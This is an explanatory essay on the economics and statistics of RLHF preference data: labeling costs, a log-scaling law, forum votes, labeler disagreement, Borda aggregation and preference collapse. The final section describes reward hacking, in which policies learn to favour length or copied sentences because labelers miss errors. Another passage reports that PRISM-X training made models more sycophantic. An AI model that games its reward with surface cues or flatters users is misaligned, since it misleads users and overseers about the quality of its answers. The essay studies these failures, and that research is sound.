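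Much of this work is writing and rating answers rather than comparing them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a Mercor contractor called Katya. She and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for judging an answer. Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. On a later project she rated conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. The rates in the table are therefore prices for an hour of judgement, and the price of a comparison depends on how many a worker can make in that hour.

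Suppose that reviewers add a fifth to the labeling time and that the developer keeps 80% of the comparisons. An ordinary labeler who earns $31 an hour and takes five minutes per comparison costs $3.88 for each usable one. An expert who earns $111 an hour and takes half an hour costs $83. The expert's hourly rate is less than four times as high, but each usable comparison costs 21 times as much, mainly because hard answers take longer to judge.

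### Contracts, instructions and delay

In his 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says a typical contract for several batches of human data costs about $500,000, though larger ones vary substantially. At the prices in the illustration, and ignoring the vendor's share, $500,000 buys about 129,000 ordinary comparisons or 6,000 expert ones. Lambert recalls in his textbook that groups building open models could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, and he gives this as one reason many of them doubted for so long that they needed RLHF.

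The textbook also describes a schedule in which the vendor delivers a batch every week for six weeks and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Teams throw out much of the first batches because they are still narrowing down their goals and methods. Some buyers have to reserve labelers weeks in advance. In the lecture, Lambert says vendors are short of supply and tend to favour large budgets and well-known names, so a small laboratory may have to wait even if it can pay. Dagens PS reports that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, has put demand from AI laboratories at three to four times what his company can deliver. He has an interest in saying so, but the rising rates for lawyers and doctors fit the claim.

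After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on instructions for each task. These can run to many pages, and outsiders almost never see them. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. Writing instructions is a fixed cost, so it is a smaller share of the total in a large project. Changing them halfway through is expensive in a project of any size, because the earlier comparisons then follow a different definition of a good answer.

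Quality control has become harder now that labelers can ask a chatbot to judge responses for them. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors doing this. When it happens, the developer pays a professional's rate for AI judgements that are recorded in the dataset as human.

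Lambert concludes that buyers spend millions on human data and waste part of the money because few teams have the staff to make full use of the data. The disorder also affects labelers. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor later told the group that it was over.

### Collecting again when the policy moves

A developer can't use even 100,000 good comparisons indefinitely, because they cover the responses the policy produced when the vendor collected the comparisons, and training changes what the policy produces.

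Suppose the original policy uses a certain style in one of every thousand responses. Ten thousand comparisons contain 20,000 responses, of which about 20 have this style. The reward model's score for the style is based on those 20, and by chance it may be too high. If it is, policy optimisation favours the style until it appears in, say, 30% of responses. If the developer then samples new pairs from the current policy, 1,000 comparisons will include about 600 responses in that style, and labelers' choices can correct the score.

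Developers call such data on-policy because it comes from the model they are currently training. Training without it caused the endless rallies in Christiano and colleagues' Pong test. Lambert stresses the need for comparisons of the current model's responses. Llama 2 suggests the scale of repeated collection, with a million comparisons spread over 14 stages, an average of more than 70,000 per stage.

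With a six-week labeling schedule, a team that keeps training while the vendor works may have labelers spend the last weeks comparing responses from a policy it has already replaced. If the team waits, its engineers and computers have less to do. Older comparisons still show what people prefer among ordinary responses, but they reveal little about a fault that appeared last week. RLHF data is therefore more of a recurring expense than a single purchase, and a developer has to consider how much each further batch will add.

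### A ceiling that rises with the logarithm

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, gives a mathematical answer. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT consider a developer with M comparisons and a KL budget K, which limits how far the policy may move from the reference policy. They conclude that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), using natural logarithms, so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

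Their model simplifies RLHF to a selection problem. Imagine a very large pool of possible responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, independently of the others. The reference policy chooses among the suitable responses without regard to their reward, so on average it gets an average one. The gain is how far above this average the trained policy can get, and it satisfies

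gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K limits the gain in reward because good responses are rare under the reference policy, and making them more common increases the KL divergence. Suppose rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution, and training raises its mean by d standard deviations without changing its width. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then d²/2. A limit of K = 2 therefore allows a gain of two standard deviations, but a gain of four requires K = 8. Aouad and his co-authors prove that no other change within the same limit can achieve a larger gain.

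M limits the achievable reward because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about other responses, so the best estimate of those responses' reward is the average. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every compared response could at best pick the highest-reward one that suits the prompt, and at most about 2pM of them will suit it. In a normal distribution, about one response in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average, one in 740 at least three, one in 32,000 at least four, and one in 3.5 million at least five. Each additional standard deviation requires searching many more responses, so the best of N grows only as √(2 log N).

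The three researchers also construct a procedure that comes close to the ceiling. With 10,000 comparisons, a developer could choose 141 responses and have labelers compare every pair, which takes 9,870 comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. This covers only about √(2M) responses instead of 2M. But the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so when both M and K are large the procedure achieves at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the ceiling. The result also holds when labelers choose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, because each response takes part in 140 comparisons and its share of wins averages out much of the noise.

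The table below shows what the law would mean for a budget. It assumes that K is large enough not to matter, leaves out the constant inside the logarithm, and uses the illustrative price of $3.88 per comparison.

| Comparisons | Possible gain, relative to 10,000 comparisons | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | $39,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.12 | $390,000 |
| 1 million | 1.22 | $3.9 million |
| 100 million | 1.41 | $390 million |
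| 10^16 | 2.00 | $39 quadrillion |

Multiplying the number of comparisons by 10,000, from 10^4 to 10^8, raises the possible gain by 41%. Doubling the possible gain at 10^4 would require 10^16 comparisons, because the logarithm of the number of comparisons would have to quadruple.

The constant left out of the table matters at these sizes. If only 1% of the responses suit any given prompt, going from 10^4 to 10^8 comparisons raises the ceiling by 65%, because fewer of the first 10,000 comparisons were relevant and the ceiling started lower. The KL budget K can also limit the ceiling. With the same 1% and K = 5, K becomes the lower of the two limits at about 7,400 comparisons, and collecting more no longer raises the ceiling. The paper recommends letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

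### How well the law fits

The MIT researchers tested the predicted dependence on M using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They took 1,000 English prompts that users had entered on Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and generated 600 responses to each with a small language model. The gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. The researchers then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

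The researchers generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The proxy picked the best of n responses, and the gold model scored the picks. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold score at any n. With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, a + b√log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80% for a + b√M and 57% for a straight line in M. With the larger proxies, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99%.

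This is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, at least when one model judges another, but much weaker evidence that gains follow the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and its difference from the square-root form was not statistically significant. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the square-root form explained 95% to 96%, and log M did very slightly better for the smallest proxy. The square root fit the larger proxies better when the labels had no noise. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but they separate later. If gains grew in proportion to log M, going from 10^4 to 10^8 comparisons would double them instead of adding 41%. The fitted curves also contain a free constant a, so the percentages in the table describe the theoretical ceiling and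 not the measured results.

Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Because more data always meant more prompts, the experiment can't show whether a developer should buy extra comparisons for old prompts or for new ones. The researchers also chose the best n using the gold scores, which a developer with real users doesn't have. They got similar results by reweighting responses in an idealised version of KL-penalised training, but didn't train a policy. They leave testing the law with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

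The proofs also assume that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. Collecting fresh comparisons from an improved policy breaks this assumption, because the earlier comparisons help determine which responses labelers see next. Ten batches of 10,000 could therefore be more useful than one batch of 100,000, and the theory does not limit how much more. The researchers list this adaptive collection as another extension for future work.

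### Fifteen million votes from a forum

If each further gain needs several times as much data, cheap data become attractive. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, used the up and down votes that readers had already cast for free on answers on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the winner. This gave them about 15 million comparisons, on which they trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

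They chose the forum after a trial with 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. The model trained on StackExchange did best on all five groups of tests, leading the next best by 11.6 percentage points on one of them. Votes from the mathematics board alone worked nearly as well as votes from the whole site, even on general questions. Comparisons on one subject can evidently teach a reward model something about answers on unrelated subjects, which is encouraging for anyone who can't buy data on every topic.

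More votes steadily improved prediction at every model size on three adversarial tests, where one of the two answers contains a planted error or misses the question. On six objective tests, such as mathematics and programming, the effect depended on model size. The 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, the 7-billion one improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not generalise to any of them. On three subjective tests, which record what people or GPT-4 preferred, more votes brought no steady improvement at any size and sometimes made predictions worse.

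Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. Early in training, their reward model relied heavily on length. It was right in 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, so its predictions fit less well with the choices of judges who like long answers. Correcting for length and formatting revealed an advantage for the 72-billion-parameter model over the 7-billion one, but still showed no improvement with more data, which Wang and colleagues leave unexplained. Their results on the test set labelled by trained experts count against style as the full explanation, because the correction made almost no difference there and the predictions still didn't improve with more data. A simpler possibility is that StackExchange voters and the experts wanted partly different things, in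 which case more votes could only make the model better at predicting the voters.

The votes were more useful as preparation for training on paid comparisons. When Wang and colleagues further trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 expert comparisons, starting from the forum-trained version raised its accuracy on one programming test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 comparisons from another collection, it added only 1.3 points. On a test of ordinary users' preferences, it added 1.9 points with the smaller collection and 0.8 with the larger. Free votes can thus replace some of the paid data, especially when a developer has little of it.

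These results don't directly confirm or contradict the √log M law. The MIT experiment measured how good the selected responses were, while most of the WorldPM tests measure how well a reward model predicts a choice. The law also treats the judge's preferences as the right target, so more comparisons always bring the proxy closer to it. Forum votes come from different judges, and with them the amount of data may not be the main constraint.

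### Fewer labels, made with more care

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, argue that poor labels were a bigger problem in open datasets than too few labels. They gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from over 40 public sources, and kept 26 million after checking them with both people and language models. In a test on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve the initial model. Adding more checked comparisons continued to help.

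People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. The second stage filtered tens of millions of further pairs automatically. In the first stage, labelers verified some of the pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labeled others, guided by similar human-verified examples. After each round, the researchers looked for comparisons that the current reward model predicted wrongly and retrieved similar ones, up to eight for each mistake and fewer where the model was right and confident. This directs expensive human attention to the reward model's weak points, and the theory behind the √log M law doesn't account for that.

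One of the resulting models, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 75.2 points over seven reward-model benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of the earlier collection, also beat that predecessor on the six benchmarks then available. A developer who already has good labels may therefore need far fewer of them than the headline totals suggest. However, benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of usefulness. Liu and colleagues show that gains at the top of RewardBench, the standard test, often fail to carry over to other benchmarks.

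Their experiments on a single round show where the improvement came from. Filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1 points to the average score, and filtering by people added 2.3. A further comparison varied what the labelers had to work with:

| What labelers had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance on how to judge it | 1.1 |
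| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 3.2 |

The researchers used a different set of comparisons for each condition, and these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. The first gain is therefore too small to mean much, but the last is well above 0.6 points. Under the full protocol, labelers had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

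The protocol raises t, the time per comparison in the cost formula, but produces more valuable labels. If it made each comparison four times as expensive, a developer with a fixed budget could collect a quarter as many. Under the √log M law, a cut from 100,000 comparisons to 25,000 lowers the ceiling by only 6%, which is a small loss if the labels are clearly better. Liu and colleagues measured scores but not spending in these tests, so they haven't shown how best to balance the number of labels against their quality. Still, collecting fewer but better labels seems right for any project that already has tens of thousands of comparisons.

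### When labelers cannot judge in the time available

Search engines and test runs can help labelers check some answers, but not others. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for Surge AI. According to Dagens PS, he devises problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then enters them into the latest ChatGPT and gets an answer within half an hour. Few people, at any hourly rate, could follow two long arguments about such a problem well enough to compare them.

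A larger budget can buy more time and better-qualified labelers, which is enough for many tasks but doesn't guarantee a correct judgement. Saunders and colleagues found mistakes even when they set no time limit. Buying more comparisons of the same kind helps even less. Suppose a flaw takes an hour to find, labelers have ten minutes, and 60% of them choose the flawed answer because it reads better. A reward model that fits these choices will score the flawed answer about 0.41 points higher. With 100 comparisons, the share of labelers who chose it would typically be between 50% and 70%, so the developer might notice some doubt. With 10,000, the share would be between 59% and 61%, and the flawed answer's higher score would be much more certain.

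## How disagreement among labelers is turned into one reward

Labelers can also split 60–40 without anyone making a mistake, because they want different things from an answer or read their instructions differently. The reward model receives the same comparisons whatever caused the split, and turns them into one score per response. Its scores therefore depend on who the labelers are as well as on how carefully they work.

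### Who labels and how often they agree

Ouyang and colleagues sent the InstructGPT labelers an anonymous survey, and 19 of the roughly 40 replied. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each person accounts for about five percentage points, so the figures are rough. The researchers say the team was clearly not representative of the people who would use the models.

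The screening test favoured candidates whose judgements matched the researchers'. The screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while the separate evaluation labelers, who took no such test, agreed 77.3% of the time, even though one would expect the screening to raise agreement within the team.

Very different patterns of disagreement can produce an average agreement rate of about 73%. Two labelers would agree 73% of the time if labelers split 84 to 16 on every pair, but also if they were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The first pattern would suggest scattered mistakes, while the second would suggest a large set of contested pairs. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one labeler judge each comparison, so most of their data can't be used to tell which pairs were contested.

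Newer datasets record more about the labelers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each of its 68,371 ratings of responses from 21 language models to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that matched the census. They also wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. The sample still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

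Low agreement among labelers doesn't by itself show that social groups disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares five datasets in which several people rated the same text. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.24 for judgements of safety to 0.44 for politeness. Age was the strongest demographic predictor of toxicity ratings, and race was the strongest for politeness ratings. Demographics predicted little about the safety ratings, which had 123 raters per item and the lowest agreement.

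### Noise, values and readings of the instructions

Some disagreement is noise. A tired labeler might choose differently tomorrow. Extra labels average out such errors unless labelers share them. Other disagreement comes from values, as when one labeler wants blunt advice and another wants tact. Extra labels then measure the split more precisely but don't resolve it.

Labelers with identical values can still read an instruction differently. In InstructGPT's final evaluation, labelers could rank a more helpful response above a more truthful or harmless one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine. Reasonable people will disagree about what counts as "slightly". Clearer wording can reduce this kind of disagreement, and Ouyang and colleagues amended instructions that proved confusing.

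A developer can estimate how much labeler disagreement is noise by showing the same labeler the same pair twice, and can test whether the instructions contribute by rewriting them and checking whether agreement improves. Standard comparison data includes only which response the labeler preferred, so the reward model can't be trained to distinguish these causes of disagreement.

### What training makes of a 60–40 split

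Suppose 60% of labelers prefer response A to response B. If these are the only two responses, fitting a Bradley-Terry model makes A's reward higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether the other 40% barely care or badly need B, because each comparison counts as one choice.

Policy optimisation then widens the split. The ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e^(gap/β), which here is 1.5^(1/β). If the reference policy gives each response half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A 98% of the time. The table shows the ideal policy's probability of A for other splits, also with an even reference policy.

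| Labelers who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 99.996% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.999% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.998% | over 99.999% |

The last column uses InstructGPT's β, though real training stops well short of these figures.

Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why the labelers disagreed. If A is correct and the 40% who chose B were careless, producing A 98% of the time is better than producing it 60% of the time. But if B is better for 40% of users, hardly any of them will get it.

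Copying the split wouldn't help those users much either. A policy that answered A at random 60% of the time would give 52% of users the response they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always answered A. To do better than 60%, the policy needs some information about who is asking.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained policy virtually disregards a minority's preferences. The effect is clearest without a KL penalty. If 51% of labelers prefer one response, it gets a slightly higher reward, and a policy that only maximises reward always produces that response.

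The KL penalty softens this but introduces another bias by pulling the policy towards the reference policy. If the reference policy answers A 80% of the time and 60% of labelers prefer B, the optimal policy answers B only 27% of the time at β = 1, but 94% of the time at β = 0.1. A β of about 0.23 would reproduce the labelers' 60% for this prompt, but a prompt where the reference policy chooses A and B equally often would need a β of 1, so no single β can reproduce the labelers' split on both.

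The bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better labels do not remove it. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family does not remove the bias. Stopping training early leaves the policy partway towards a biased target.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. The policy maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r. If B scores 0.41 higher than A, the policy chooses B 60% of the time. Rewarding variety across all strings of text could encourage gibberish, so they tested a version that rewards it only among responses that resemble natural language.

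In tests with Llama-2-7B, the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 under this method. With the smaller OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The method therefore brought both policies closer to the reward model's preferences, but they still didn't match them. These figures don't measure whether people liked the responses better.

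Matching the split among labelers suits questions of preference better than questions with a correct answer. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a new vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. A model advising the chain should reflect whether customers divide 90–10 or 20–80. On a question with a correct answer, matching the split would preserve the labelers' errors. If 40% of them picked the wrong answer, the policy would be trained to give it 40% of the time.

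### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model has to fit all the comparisons at once, so comparisons with a third response can change how it ranks responses A and B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analysed this for data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context could be the labeler's income or values, a passing mood, or which of two sets of instructions the labeler was following.

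If the data is unlimited and every pair of responses comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B gets the highest reward because it wins an average of 70% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%, even though most labelers rank A first.

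| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both of the other responses, but B has the highest average win rate. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 points above A, which implies that B beats A 58% of the time, when it actually wins 40%. Without C in the data, A would score highest. The ranking can therefore depend on which other responses the developer sampled. Favoring B is reasonable here, since every labeler ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last.

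The Borda count works much less well for a minority with a lot at stake. In the paper's example, a company builds a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college, and asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, American financial aid for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is a small convenience for the majority but a serious loss for students who need the money.

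Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of usefulness by reading about the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 units. The average user gains 3.2 units, yet the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons and scores ln 4, or 1.39 points, lower than the one that omits it. The comparisons would look the same if the low-income students gained only 2 units, but then omitting the grant would be better on average.

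Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ordering by average utility from comparisons alone, however many are collected. Ratings on a scale, such as those in PRISM, give some information about how strongly people prefer a response, although one person may give a 90 where another with the same opinion gives a 70.

Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The Borda count limits their influence because it depends on how each person ranks a response among the alternatives, not on how strongly they prefer it.

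If hidden context adds random variation of the same kind to every response, then under mild conditions the fitted reward still ranks responses by average utility. Ordinary inconsistency therefore mainly increases the number of comparisons a project needs, whereas systematic differences between people can reverse the ranking.

The Borda count also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-response example, the 60% who want A could falsely rank B last. B's average would drop to 40%, and A would win. Paid labelers who judge strangers' prompts have little to gain from this, but people who give feedback on a chatbot they use themselves might benefit.

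### Whose opinions reward models favour

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on opinion questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted these scores into a probability distribution, with each answer's probability proportional to e^r, where r is its score, and compared the distribution with a group of people's answers. The alignment measure runs from 0 for the greatest possible difference to 1 for a perfect match.

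For answers on an ordered scale, alignment depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the reward model's distribution into the group's. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four answers, while the reward model puts all its probability on the first. Half the probability must move one step, and the largest possible move is three steps, so the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

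The level of alignment depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for PRISM participants as a whole. The order of the groups was more stable, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 on 493 questions from American opinion surveys, covering 60 groups. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also aligned comparatively well with people earning under $30,000 a year, but badly with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The order of income groups was very consistent between models, with a correlation of 0.91, but the order of ethnic groups was much less consistent, at 0.3.

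Some of this pattern may come from the method. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally produces a flat distribution, which is closer to that of a group with divided opinions than to that of a group whose members mostly agree. If people with extreme political views answer more uniformly, they would rank low for that reason alone. The results also can't be attributed to labelers, since a reward model starts as a pretrained language model and may have acquired its leanings during pretraining.

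Stereotyping varied more from model to model. In one test, one of the seven models preferred stereotyped sentences across all the demographic groups, while others showed no clear preference. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than about some other groups.

Elle then tried to move the reward models towards particular groups by adding to the prompt a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the group's defining trait with the answer filled in. Most models matched the target group better without the addition. The changes were statistically detectable but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. A plausible reason is that ordinary preference data rarely describes the person judging, so the models had little chance to learn how such a description should affect a score.

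### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Another approach is to predict each labeler's judgement separately. Xu and colleagues built a model that takes in a text together with learned representations of the labeler and the labeler's demographic traits, and sends these to two or three of several specialised subnetworks, which predict that person's rating. On a toxicity dataset with more than 17,000 labelers, it was more accurate than every model it was compared with in every demographic group. On safety, where demographics predict little, a fine-tuned Llama model did better, which suggests that the method needs groups that differ in how they rate. Xu and colleagues tested the model on predicting ratings, not as a reward for RLHF, where a developer would still have to decide whose predicted rating to maximise.

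Such methods need personal data and work best with several judgements of the same item, so a fixed budget covers fewer different pairs. Under the √log M law, that seems a small loss in exchange for learning which pairs people disagree about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that needs no information about labelers. It gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, response A has a mean μ_A and a spread σ_A, and the probability that A beats B is

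Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread marks a response on which hidden context matters. The developer can then favour responses that score acceptably even near the bottom of their distribution.

They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which labelers judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward models' training data did not show which criterion applied to each pair. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

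| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, judged by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the table assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. It did worse than the standard model at first, but with the cautious rule it had roughly half as many failures as the standard model and lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. This is encouraging for conflicts between safety and helpfulness, where a developer wants to avoid responses that do badly on either count. The cautious rule wouldn't preserve the Pell Grant information, since it penalises content that people value very differently.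 The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and did not train a policy.

Personalisation aims to give each user the response that suits them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. All but some of the prompted versions used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

- the generic model, with no further training
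- the generic model or a larger one, with a description of the participant in its prompt
- a model trained with DPO on the pooled preferences of PRISM participants
- a model trained on the same preferences with a learned representation of each participant

Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM data to the generic and prompted ones, but personalised training brought only a marginal gain over pooled training. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can also partly adapt to users, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions. The gain may also have been limited by the amount of data, since PRISM has only about 46 ratings per participant.

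The result weakens the case for modeling every user separately, at least at this scale. It doesn't show that a single reward suits everyone, because a small average gain could include a large gain for people with unusual preferences. Training on these preferences also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded both traits in conversations that lasted minutes, which is little evidence of whether the traits are good for them over months.

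Developers could also train a model for each group instead of each person. Ouyang and colleagues raise this possibility, along with giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. They note that a model serving one group can still affect everyone else, and that someone has to decide which groups to represent and how people can opt out.

### The case for one written standard

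A developer can instead write down how the model should behave and ask labelers to apply that standard in place of their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues point to the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 for principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. Such a standard could require the college chatbot to mention financial aid to anyone who might qualify, even if most users would rather skip it. Writing one takes less work than modelling every labeler and addresses disagreement that comes from vague instructions.

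No method of adding up preferences is neutral. Lambert cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness criteria. People can read a written standard and object to it, but RLHF normally uses the Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

Someone still has to write the standard. For InstructGPT, the researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases with the labelers in a chat room, so the model partly reflects the researchers' preferences too. General principles also leave room for judgement, as the word "slightly" did, and labelers may follow their own values where the text is vague. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its intended model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec, but Lambert notes that the steps from such a document to the labels, and from the labels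 to the model's behaviour, remain largely unaudited. Without access to the labels, outsiders who find a departure from the standard can't tell whether it began with the labelers, the reward model or policy optimisation.

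## How labelers' blind spots become features of the reward model

Labelers who apply the same written standard can still make the same mistake, because some faults are hard for anyone to find in a few minutes. When labelers can't check an answer, they judge it by visible cues such as length, formatting or a confident tone. These cues are often reasonable guides to quality, but the reward model learns only from the labelers' choices, so it can learn to reward the cues themselves. The policy then produces more of them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call exploiting such surface features the most common form of reward hacking.

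### How missed errors add weight to length

Suppose a reward model gives a points to a correct answer and b points to a long one. Labelers compare pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains an error, and one is long and the other short. A labeler who notices the error picks the correct answer. A labeler who misses it picks the longer answer 70% of the time. If half the pairs have a long correct answer and half have a short correct one, the Bradley-Terry model fits these choices exactly:

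| Errors noticed | Correct answer wins when it is long | Correct answer wins when it is short | Weight of correctness (a) | Weight of length (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 88% | 72% | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 76% | 44% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 73% | 37% | 0.23 | 0.76 |

The labelers' preference for longer answers is the same in every row. Length gains weight only because they notice fewer errors and so judge by length more often. Once they notice fewer than about 29% of the errors, a long wrong answer scores higher than a short correct one.

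At 20%, the long wrong answer leads by 0.24 points. If the reference policy gives these two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives the wrong one 92% of the time. A long correct answer would score highest, so training still rewards correctness. But adding words is usually much easier for a policy than finding the right answer to a hard question.

Asking more people about each pair and taking the majority vote strengthens any error that more than half of the labelers make. A single labeler picks the short correct answer 44% of the time, but a majority of 101 independent labelers would pick it only about 11% of the time.

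### Copied sentences

The summarising experiment by Ziegler and colleagues is an early case of a policy learning its labelers' shortcut. The trained models copied 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries word for word from the source. The labelers' instructions didn't penalise copying, and some labelers may have taken it as a sign of accuracy.

The shortcut had some merit because copying usually produced accurate summaries. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying models were accurate in 26 and 29 cases. Models that had only imitated human summaries were accurate in 8 and 19, and they often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. One explanation for the copying is therefore that it was the easiest way to be accurate.

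Ziegler and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. When a program copied the first three sentences of each text, labelers also preferred the result to the human summary, 97% and 89% of the time. That second comparison didn't involve a reward model, so the preference came from the labelers themselves.

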